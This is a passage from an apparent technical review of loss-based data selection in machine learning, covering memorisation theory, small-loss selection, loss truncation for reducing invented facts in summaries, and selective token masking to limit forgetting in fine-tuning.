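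Feldman calculates this for 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with the *i*-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. If some labels are wrong, not memorising adds less error, but it still adds some as long as the given label is the most likely one. The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled example of a common kind, because the learner can infer the right label from the other examples of that kind.

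Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on pictures. They defined the memorisation score of a training example as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it is left out of training. To estimate the scores, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, even though some were mislabelled, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6.

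On CIFAR-100, the researchers looked for memorised training pictures that strongly affected the network's answer on a particular test picture. They found 1,015 such pairs, which included 888 different test pictures. Of these test pictures, 774 depended strongly on just one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

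The choice of pairs guaranteed a large effect on those 888 pictures. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, a flaw in how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar things from different sets of photographs. On MNIST, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that co-teaching could drop more than half of that dataset and gain accuracy.

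The theory also has some support in text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it empirically on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as support. The survey also warns that memorising can hurt when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases help a model handle new combinations of what it has learned. If so, leaving a rare case out of training also makes the model worse at handling such combinations.

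### Training on the easy, hard or ambiguous third

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compared easy and hard examples directly, using a language model as a classifier. They trained the model on all the data and, after every epoch, recorded the probability it gave each example's correct label. This probability stayed high for easy examples, stayed low for hard ones, and fluctuated for ambiguous ones. They then trained new models, each on one third of the data. The table gives accuracy for WinoGrande, in which a model chooses between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, and for a similar test that other researchers wrote independently.

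| Training data | WinoGrande | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models trained on the easiest third of the examples did worse on both tests than models trained on a random third. WinoGrande's makers had removed predictable questions from its evaluation set, which probably favours models trained on hard examples, but the thirds ranked in the same order on the independent test. On three other datasets, models trained on the hard third or the ambiguous third also did better on unfamiliar test material than models trained on a random third.

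Easy examples are still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for the model to learn.

The researchers also checked how many of the hard examples were mislabelled. They flipped some labels, trained a small classifier to spot the flipped ones from the model's low confidence, and ran it on the original data. It flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest. Low confidence can therefore indicate an error, but about a third of the flagged examples were sound. In this carefully checked dataset, there were too few errors to spoil the hardest third of the data.

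### Giving the mistakes extra weight

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) did the opposite of small-loss selection in *Just Train Twice*. They trained an ordinary classifier for a limited time and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second classifier on each listed example many times per epoch and on every other example once.

Their datasets contain misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can score well by relying on the background but then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and few of the blond people are men. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments it is to judge whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the group where each method did worst.

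| Dataset | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Trained twice: average | Trained twice: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% |

The gain came from the list of mistakes, which included most of the examples from the rare groups. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures, and 87.5% of them were on the list. Blond men made up 0.9% of the CelebA training pictures, and 94.7% of them were on the list. A developer who dropped the listed examples instead of repeating them would have deleted most of each group. It hardly mattered which pictures from a group were listed. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed example for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds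 only fell from 86.7% to 86%. The network was learning a pattern that several examples shared, unlike the isolated cases in Feldman's theory.

The researchers chose the method's settings using a validation set in which people had marked each example's group. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of the ordinary classifiers in the table. As few as 119 marked pictures were enough for Waterbirds, but someone still had to know which groups to mark.

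### Rare classes disappear first

Small-loss selection works especially poorly when a dataset contains both wrong labels and rare classes. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) attributes this to networks learning common classes first and mistaking rare ones for them, which gives correct examples of rare classes high losses. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that wrongly labelled pictures in a common class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled pictures in a rare one. A single cutoff for the whole dataset would therefore select the wrongly labelled pictures before the correctly labelled rare ones.

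In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed 99% of the MNIST training examples for the digits 0 to 4, so that those digits made up roughly 1% of the remaining data. They then corrupted between 10% and 40% of the labels. The rare digits made up only 0.05% to 0.12% of the examples that co-teaching selected.

To give neglected examples a chance, their method scores each example by its average loss over several epochs, minus an allowance that grows the less often the networks have selected it, and trains on the examples with the lowest scores. A neglected example's label is probably right if training on it lowers its loss, and probably wrong if the loss stays high. With 10% noise, this method raised test accuracy by nearly 30 points and the rare digits' share of the selection from 0.09% to 0.60%, which still left them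 under-represented.

A simpler fix is to compare losses only within a class. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends this because losses in different classes may not be comparable. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) also found that co-teaching and related methods discard rare classes, and it uses class-balanced selection to keep those classes in training.

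Ordinary text isn't divided into classes. A developer could sort statements into birthplaces, dates and so on, and keep the easiest of each, but that would still favour famous people's birthplaces over Ada Brown's. The trial period of Xia and colleagues needs no classes, and it would probably keep the Hubbard County example, since a large model can memorise a fact after a few repetitions. But the model could memorise a false birthplace just as easily, so a falling loss is weaker evidence that a statement is true than that a picture's label is correct.

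### When easy examples are the better choice

The strongest argument for dropping hard examples comes from noisy data. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tried training on only the 10% of each batch with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, this gave 90% accuracy, against 87% for random selection. After they randomised 10% of the labels, it gave 28%, against 85% for random selection, because the network was then training mainly on mislabelled examples.

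Easy examples can also be the better choice when all the labels are correct but there are few training examples. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. Examples far from the boundary are easy, and those close to it are hard. With few training examples per adjustable weight, the classifier did better when trained on the easiest ones, which show roughly where the boundary runs. With many, it did better when trained on the hardest, which add detail once the rough position is known. The researchers saw the same reversal when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10.

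A language model in fine-tuning fits neither case neatly. It has far more weights than training examples, which suggests scarcity, but pretraining has already taught it the basics. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuning itself, with 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Giving less weight to low-probability tokens worked better than the ordinary loss where a model was already strong in a subject, and worse where it was weak. In between, neither was consistently better. A plausible reason is that when a strong model gives text a low probability, the text is often faulty, whereas a weak model more often just hasn't learned the material. But even a model that is strong overall can give a correct statement a low probability because it lacks that particular fact.

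Dropping high-loss examples makes sense when wrong labels are common and scattered and the data include plenty of examples of everything the model should learn. It also makes sense when the model has too little data to learn even the basics. It does harm when the labels are mostly right and important cases appear only once or twice, as in a carefully checked set of biographies, where nearly every birthplace is correct and appears once. A developer has little reason to drop the hard facts from such a set to improve accuracy, so the case for dropping them has to rest on making the model invent fewer facts.

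### Asking whether a hard example is learnable

Mindermann and colleagues also proposed a way to keep hard examples without keeping the errors. They train a second, often smaller, reference model on separate data from the same source, and score each example by a difference:

score = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

RHO-LOSS scores each example by its loss under the model in training minus its loss under a reference model trained on separate data, then trains on the tenth of each batch with the highest scores. An example the model has already learned scores low because its loss under that model is low. An example with a wrong label also scores low, because nothing in the separate data predicts the label, so both losses are high and roughly cancel. An example scores high when the model in training does badly on it and the reference model does well, which suggests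 that it follows a pattern the model in training has yet to learn.

The experiment also included a strict form of easy-only training, which used only the 10% of each batch with the lowest loss under the reference model. The table gives final accuracies. Clothing-1M contains a million clothing pictures from the web, with many naturally occurring label errors, and CoLA tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical.

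| Data | Random selection | Highest current loss | Lowest reference loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% noise | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% noise | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| CoLA | 76% | 78% | 69% | 80% |

Selecting only easy examples coped with noisy data, as its defenders would expect, but it did worse than random selection in every row of the table. Some of the damage comes from keeping so little data and from repeating examples the network had already learned, so a milder cutoff would probably do less harm.

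RHO-LOSS still skips hard examples that the reference model hasn't learned either. If the reference model has learned multiplication, its loss on "408" might be 0.4, which gives a score of about 3.5. But unless its data mentioned Ada Brown, its loss on "Hubbard" would be as high as the first model's. The score would then be near zero, and training would skip her birthplace along with "Sydney" and "risotto". The problem is milder for rare classes. In a test where 20 of 100 classes supplied 80% of the data, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer examples of the rare classes than random selection did. Mindermann and colleagues call for research on how this affects minority groups, and suggest training the reference model on balanced data.

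Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied the same difference to single tokens. They first trained a small language model further on mathematical web pages in the ordinary way and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. They suggest that the tokens whose loss stayed high are inherently unpredictable. But the loss would also stay high on a fact that appears only in the held-out text, because the model never had a chance to learn it.

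Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on high-quality mathematical text, then trained the main model on only the 60% of tokens with the largest difference in loss between the two models. The main model's average accuracy on mathematics and science tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For a larger model trained on 70% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. Mathematics suits this method because the same few rules apply across many problems. They also improved average results on general tasks, but an average over such tasks reveals little about whether a model learns facts that appear only once.

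### Certainty, truth and the hidden gap

Filtering facts by loss relies on the model giving higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related assumption in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. They had five models answer difficult mathematics and science questions many times each, and measured how strongly each model favoured its top token choices while writing each answer.

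They scored how well this certainty ranked pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Their best measure scored 0.740 at identifying which of two questions a model answered correctly more often, but only 0.615 at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. A measure that used only the probability of the most likely token scored 0.659 and 0.528 on the same two tasks. Very easy and very hard questions account for some of the gap between 0.740 and 0.615. On questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the 0.740 fell to 0.666.

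Certainty also depended on the type of token. It was higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words, and higher for later parts of a word than for the first part. If a system splits "Hubbard" into "Hub" and "bard", a cutoff might drop "Hub", which carries the information, and keep "bard", which only completes the spelling. Zhou and colleagues measured certainty on the models' own answers, whereas loss is measured on text that somebody else wrote, so their results are only indirect evidence about filtering. They still give little reason to expect that the claims a model finds easy are the true ones.

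Small-loss selection disproportionately drops examples from rare groups, which can leave a capability gap that overall accuracy hides. This matters for honesty because a true statement about accuracy can then mislead. "This classifier is right 97% of the time" would be true of the ordinary Waterbirds network, but it would mislead anyone asking about a waterbird on land.

A language model could warn the user instead. Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens of an answer already contained much of the information about which questions a model was likely to get right, which suggests that the model has something to base a warning on. But training only on easy examples gives it no practice in using that information. When a developer drops a hard example, they remove the question as well as the answer, so the model doesn't learn the fact or how to say that it lacks it.

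## Dropping high-loss sentences to reduce invented facts

Small-loss selection makes most sense when the hard examples teach an unwanted habit. For example, news editors often write headlines with details that the article doesn't contain, so a model trained to write headlines from these articles learns to add such details too. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed dropping the headlines with the highest loss to weaken this habit in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*.

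### Why the loss follows bad examples

The loss has no upper limit, so a model that gives even one training headline a probability of zero has an infinite total loss, however well it predicts the rest. Training therefore pushes the model to give some probability to everything in the data, including the mistakes.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this with numbers in place of text. Most of the data lie around 0, and a smaller, faulty group lies far to the right. The model is a single bell curve (a Gaussian), so it can't represent two groups. The curve with the lowest average loss has the same mean and variance as the whole dataset. If 70% of the data lay around 0 and 30% around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 1, that curve would peak at 3 and have a standard deviation of 4.7. The model's most likely output would be a number that hardly ever occurs in the data.

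Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, trace the problem to the size of the training steps, which can be very large when the model assigns a faulty text a probability near zero.

Total variation distance is less sensitive to such examples. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between how likely people and the model are to write each possible headline. It is 0 if nobody could tell the model's headlines from people's and 1 if an ideal judge always could. A small faulty group can change it only slightly, and in the bell-curve example, minimising it keeps the curve on the main group. But computing it requires knowing how likely people are to write each headline, so Kang and Hashimoto looked for a way to approximate it with the ordinary loss.

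### What the high-loss headlines contain

Kang and Hashimoto used Gigaword, a collection of about four million news headlines, each paired with the first sentence of its article. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article's first sentence. In one pair, the sentence announces a new Microsoft operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday. A model that learns to predict "Thursday" there will also add weekdays to other headlines.

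The headlines that needed new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts.

Headline length could distort this comparison, because these losses must be totals over a headline, and longer headlines have more words to add up. A loss of 20.5 on a single word would mean a probability of about one in 800 million. Gigaword headlines average just over eight words. For length alone to explain the gap, headlines with new facts would have to average about 11 words and the others fewer than 7.

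*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) sorted Gigaword headlines by the share of their words that also appear in the source text. Headlines in the quarter with the least overlap, where new facts should be most common, average 8.03 words, compared with 8.17 in the quarter with the most. This evidence is indirect, because low overlap can also come from paraphrasing, but it makes headline length an unlikely explanation.

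Length matters more in other data. In WikiHow, a collection of instructions with one-sentence summaries, the quarter of summaries with the least overlap averages 7.63 words and the quarter with the most averages 5.49, so a cutoff on total loss would favour short summaries that copy. Kang and Hashimoto's published code averages the loss over positions in the text. But programs usually pad the shorter texts in a batch to the length of the longest, and if the padding has zero loss, this average still favours short texts.

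### Training on everything, then dropping the worst

Loss truncation has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the examples in the ordinary way.
2. Keep a record of the most recent 10,000 losses, and from it estimate the cutoff above which a chosen share *c* of the examples lies.
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the cutoff, and update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.

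Kang and Hashimoto trained the model for 100,000 updates in the ordinary stage and another 100,000 in the truncated stage. Early in training, loss is a poor guide to which headlines are faulty, so dropping examples then would remove many good ones. A headline with an invented weekday can also still teach the model how people phrase headlines. But for half of its updates, the model trains on all the bad headlines too, so the second stage has to weaken a habit the model already has.

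The cutoff is a version of the capped loss from self-paced learning, but the cap moves to keep a fixed share *c* of examples excluded, however much the model improves. An excluded example can therefore be included only if another is dropped.

Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6 for the headlines, which drops 60% of them. If 35% of the headlines are bad, the dropped ones include good headlines that make up at least 25% of the data, or 38% of all the good ones. These minimums hold only if every bad headline has a higher loss than every good one. In practice the losses of the two groups overlap, and for each bad headline kept, one more good headline is dropped.

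### What the mathematical bound guarantees

Kang and Hashimoto proved that for any *c* between 0 and 1,

TV(model, people)² ≤ ½ KL(kept data ‖ model) + 2*c* + *c*²

where TV is the total variation distance and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model's average loss on the kept data minus the lowest average loss that any model could reach on them.

The proof adds two bounds. Removing a share *c* of the data shifts its distribution by a distance of at most *c*. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance between the model and the kept data is at most √(KL/2). The distance between the model and human-written text is therefore at most √(KL/2) + *c*, and squaring this and rounding up gives the formula.

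The bound can be useful when *c* is small. Suppose a model matches 80% of the data perfectly and gives the other 20% zero probability, so the true distance is 0.2. Without truncation, the divergence is infinite and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. With *c* = 0.2, the bound is 0.66.

At *c* = 0.6, the value used in the headline experiment, 2*c* + *c*² is 1.56. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even for a model that fits the kept data perfectly. It can be informative only if *c* is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The sum from the proof, √(KL/2) + *c*, is tighter, but at *c* = 0.6 it is informative only if the KL divergence is below 0.32. For an eight-word headline, that means an excess loss below 0.04 per word, and a real model is unlikely to fit the data that closely.

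Even a tight bound would not keep the model from inventing facts, because it limits the model's distance from headlines that people wrote. At a distance of zero, the model would add facts in 35% of its headlines, as the editors did. A model that never added facts would have a distance of at least 0.35. The theorem also holds whichever examples the developer drops, so any gain in accuracy has to come from high-loss headlines being more likely to contain new facts, a tendency observed in Gigaword.

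### Results for headlines

The table shows results for ordinary training and loss truncation, each with different ways of choosing the output headline. Random sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities. Beam search extends several partial headlines at once and returns the most probable finished one. Rejection sampling draws many headlines and picks one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss.

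The overall score reflects how hard it is to tell the model's headlines from people's, with 1 being best. It equals quality plus diversity minus 1, apart from rounding. For the factual rating, crowd workers judged how much of a headline's information was also in the article.

| Training and output | Overall | Quality | Diversity | Factual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
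| Ordinary, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Truncation, random sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Not rated |
| Truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Headlines by people | – | – | – | 3.63 |

With random sampling, truncation raised the quality of the headlines by 0.12 and lowered their diversity by 0.10. These two changes are more informative than the net gain of 0.03, which was measured on 312 articles and is small enough to be chance.

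The best factual rating, 3.79, comes from truncation combined with rejection sampling, which selects for low loss twice, once in training and once when generating headlines. Kang and Hashimoto didn't have workers rate the factual accuracy of truncation alone or of rejection sampling from an ordinary model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the improvement came from training. Rejection sampling may account for much of it, because beam search, which also favours probable headlines, raised the ordinary model's rating from 2.96 to 3.51 with no change in training.

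Over a third of the human headlines add facts, which makes a rating above theirs less surprising. Kang and Hashimoto say that truncation biases the model towards "only the easily predicted (and likely factually accurate) titles". The combined method reduces diversity to 0.12.

### More accurate, or more copied

Ladhak and colleagues tested truncation without rejection sampling on BART, a pretrained language model that developers often fine-tune for summarising. They called a summary faithful if everything in it followed from the source. On Gigaword, truncation raised faithfulness from 83.33% to 87.17%. But it also raised the share of words copied from the source from 76.12% to 79.55%, and a model that copies more has fewer chances to make a mistake.

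To separate the two effects, they trained comparison models on summaries with different amounts of copying and did nothing else to improve accuracy. One copied 73.64% of its words and was faithful 86.67% of the time, and another copied 86.94% and was faithful 89.17% of the time. Linear interpolation between them gives about 87.8% faithfulness at the truncated model's level of copying, slightly higher than the truncated model's actual score. The difference is tiny for a sample of 200 articles, but there is no sign that truncation helped beyond making the model copy more.

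In one of their WikiHow examples, the ordinary model summarized a passage on avoiding dehydration as "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and the truncated model wrote "Drink plenty of water". Both summaries are faithful, but the truncated model's leaves out the reason for drinking water.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, explain why selection by loss favours copying. They examined models at ten stages of fine-tuning and found that copying was learned very early. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, about 70% of the training summaries contain unsupported content, and the models learned to produce it later and with less confidence. Low loss is therefore partly a sign of copying. When the researchers skipped the easiest tokens instead of the hardest, on other news data, the models copied less.

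Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off on XSum in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*. As they raised the share of sentences dropped from zero to 70%, the proportion of summaries that an automatic checker judged faithful rose only from 34.6% to 38.8%. The summaries also contained fewer words that weren't in the source article, and their score for word overlap with the human summaries fell from 45.1 to 42.7.

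### When unsupported names are easy to predict

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used five datasets to test whether high loss marks unsupported content. Three pair texts with simpler versions: Cochrane (medical reviews), MedEasi (medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences). The other two, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, pair news articles with summaries. The researchers counted a simplified text or summary as unsupported if it contained a name, date, number or, in the medical datasets, a medical condition that was absent from the source.

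The loss columns show BART's average loss on supported and unsupported training summaries after one pass through the data. The other columns show how often the trained models' outputs were unsupported.

| Collection | Loss, supported | Loss, unsupported | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEasi | 0.032 | 0.080 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 0.034 | 0.055 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
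| Cochrane | 0.437 | 0.651 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.112 | 0.134 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum | 0.043 | 0.049 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Truncation worked best on MedEasi, where unsupported summaries had two and a half times the loss of supported ones. It worked least well on XSum, where the loss of unsupported summaries was only 14% higher. Five datasets is a small sample, but the pattern supports Flores and Cohan's explanation that truncation fails when unsupported text isn't harder to predict.

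Low loss on ordinary words can mask an improbable name, so Flores and Cohan also tried adding up the loss over only names, dates and similar items, and dropping the examples with the highest totals. Compared with plain truncation, this reduced unsupported outputs by 22 percentage points on Cochrane and about 7 on ASSET.

The Cochrane gain came with a drop in word overlap with the human summaries, from 44.7 after ordinary training to 37.6 with plain truncation and 21.8 with truncation by names. Truncation by names adds up the loss over every name, so it tends to drop summaries that mention many names, whether or not the source supports them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model mentioning fewer names and numbers, which reduces coverage.

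On XSum, unsupported names had a lower loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so a cutoff on the loss of names would tend to remove the wrong examples. A likely reason is that Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on these same summaries. It may have memorised some of the unsupported names, which would lower their loss.

Flores and Cohan got the largest improvement over plain truncation without using loss. They deleted every sentence of a training summary that contained a name or number missing from its article. On CNN/DailyMail, this lowered unsupported outputs to 32.0%, nearly 27 points below plain truncation. Checking claims directly worked much better there than using loss to guess which were unsupported, but it requires an article to check against.

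### Looking at the rest of the prediction

*Error Norm Truncation* (2023) replaces the loss with a score based on the whole prediction, which separates a model that has no idea from one that is confident of a different word:

error norm = √((1 − *p*)² + Σ *q*ⱼ²)

Here *p* is the probability of the word in the text and the *q*ⱼ are the probabilities of all the other words. When a model gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.002, the error norm is about 1.00 if the model spreads the rest over a thousand counties and 1.38 if it puts 95% on one other county. A cutoff of 1.35, one of the values tested in the paper, drops "Hubbard" only in the second case.

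The paper marked the exact unsupported words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines, and the error norm separated them from the other words more clearly than loss did. Error norm truncation also helped with translation. When the researchers added enough untranslated sentences to enlarge the training data by half, a standard quality score was 28.6 with ordinary training, 29.4 with loss truncation and 32.4 with error norm truncation. On CNN/DailyMail summaries the gains were small, and the tests measured word overlap with human summaries, not factual accuracy.

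The error norm is an awkward criterion for improving honesty. It keeps "Hubbard" in training when the model has no strong prediction of Ada Brown's birthplace, and training on such words is suspected of encouraging guesses. If the model strongly predicts a wrong birthplace, "Hubbard" is dropped, even though this is when correction is most needed. This selection makes sense as a defence against faulty text, which is the method's purpose.

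Ji and colleagues avoid a cutoff by multiplying each token's loss by *p*/(γ + (1 − γ)*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 weights each token by its probability. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps 91% of its weight, but "Hubbard" keeps only 2%. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites both this method and loss truncation, though recent work on fine-tuning selects individual tokens more often than whole sentences.

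### Faithfulness without honesty

These experiments measure whether a summary follows from a supplied text, not whether it is true. If an article wrongly places Ada Brown's birth in Cass County, a faithful summary repeats the error, while one that corrects it to "Hubbard County" is truthful but unfaithful.

Details that an article doesn't support are often still true. Cao and colleagues used a set of BART's XSum summaries in which people had checked 835 names, numbers and similar items. The articles didn't support 252 of these, but 118 of the 252 were true. A method that removes everything unsupported would remove those 118 along with the 134 false ones.

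The same researchers showed that high loss can train a model to recognise missing information, which truncation can't do because it discards the example. They gave the model a "reject" option for names and numbers. Rejecting an item the model can't predict avoids the loss on it, but a penalty discourages overuse. Given the text leading up to each checked item, the model rejected 77.6% of the false ones, 25.4% of the true additions and 13.0% of the items that the article supported. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it might also reject correct items that are hard to predict, such as a figure that requires arithmetic.

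One article in the test set describes a new cancer research centre in Manchester without giving the amount of its funding. The ordinary model wrote that the university had received £3.5 million, and its other candidate headlines gave different amounts. The model with the reject option, which used its reject probabilities to rank candidate summaries, wrote only that details of the centre had been revealed. This summary contained no invented number, but it didn't indicate that the amount was missing. Readers may not notice such a gap in a summary, whereas a model asked directly how much money the centre received has to answer, guess or say that it lacks the information.

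## Masking individual hard tokens in language-model fine-tuning

When a headline contains one improbable weekday, loss truncation drops the whole headline, whereas masking single tokens removes only the weekday from the loss. The 2.5 perplexity cutoff in the Ada Brown example comes from Selective Token Masking, which Wu, Tam and colleagues designed to stop models from forgetting and tested mainly on programming and mathematics.

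### What Selective Token Masking preserves

The idea of masking hard tokens came from the observation that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it wrote itself. Wu, Tam and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write 32 answers to each programming problem and kept correct ones. These had an average perplexity of 1.16, compared with 4.83 for human-written solutions. The two sets differ in who wrote them and how predictable they are. Masking separates these differences because it removes the surprising tokens from the loss and leaves the human solution otherwise intact.

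Masking also takes much less processor time. Scoring the human solutions with the untuned model took 4.5 minutes, while generating and checking the model's own answers took 16.8 hours.

The table shows the model's accuracy before and after training on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, ARC contains science questions, and BIRD contains questions that the model has to turn into database queries.

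| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MBPP (trained task) | MATH | GSM8K | ARC | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.3% | 31.4% | 72.6% | 78.2% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.9% | 23.3% | 18.5% | 59.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard tokens masked | 61.1% | 32.0% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 20.7% |

These runs are the source of the average changes on other tasks given earlier, −34.71% with ordinary fine-tuning and −0.16% with masking. The trained task changed by −2.23% and +3.20%, relative to its starting score. (The masked model's scores in the table actually average +1.9% on the other tasks, close to a figure the paper gives elsewhere. Next to a loss of a third, the discrepancy hardly matters.)

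The choice of which tokens to mask matters a great deal. Masking a random quarter of the tokens left the other tasks at −40.41% and the trained task at −9.84%. Masking the easiest quarter left them at −33.01% and −14.73%, respectively. So the benefit of masking hard tokens doesn't come simply from training on less text.

A small share of extremely improbable tokens seems to cause most of the forgetting. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP lowered performance on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001 reduced that drop to 2.9%, though performance on MBPP itself still fell by 11.4%. "Hubbard", which had a probability of 0.002, would have stayed in training at that cutoff. A developer who only wants to limit forgetting may therefore be able to keep most of the facts that the usual cutoff masks.

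The protection of other skills also does not depend on whether the easy text is true. Wu, Tam and colleagues trained Llama on its own wrong answers to the programming problems. It scored 56.1% on MBPP, compared with 60.6% after training on its correct answers, but did about equally well on GSM8K (77.0% versus 77.3%) and ARC (80.2% versus 79.3%).

The researchers ran two further tests on the models trained on MBPP. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required format, Llama scored 73.7% before training, 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.8% after fine-tuning with masking. On about 500 harmful requests, Gemma refused 98.5% before training, 98.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.7% after fine-tuning with masking. Refusing a harmful request differs from admitting ignorance, so the second result provides little evidence about honesty.

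### How little the model changed

Masking hard tokens helps keep a model from forgetting because it changes the weights very little. The overall size of the change to Llama's weights was 17.75 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.55 with masking. For Gemma, the figures were 5.69 and 0.45.

The gains on the trained task are correspondingly small. The MBPP test has 378 problems, so the percentages mean that Llama solved 224 before training and 231 after masked training. The difference could easily be chance. Gemma solved 193 both before and after.

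One comparison run gives further reason to doubt that the gain came from learning. Wu, Tam and colleagues trained on all the tokens but penalised the model for departing from its original predictions. The measured weight change was 0, yet the MBPP score rose by 2.24% and the other tasks changed by only −0.24%. The model can hardly have learned much Python without a measurable change in its weights, so an improvement of 2 or 3% on this test may reflect chance or trivial changes in the output.

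Ordinary fine-tuning also looks less destructive at a lower learning rate, which means each training step moves the weights less. When the researchers cut the rate to one two-hundredth of its original value, Llama's drop in performance on the other tasks shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its MBPP score rose by 1.33%.

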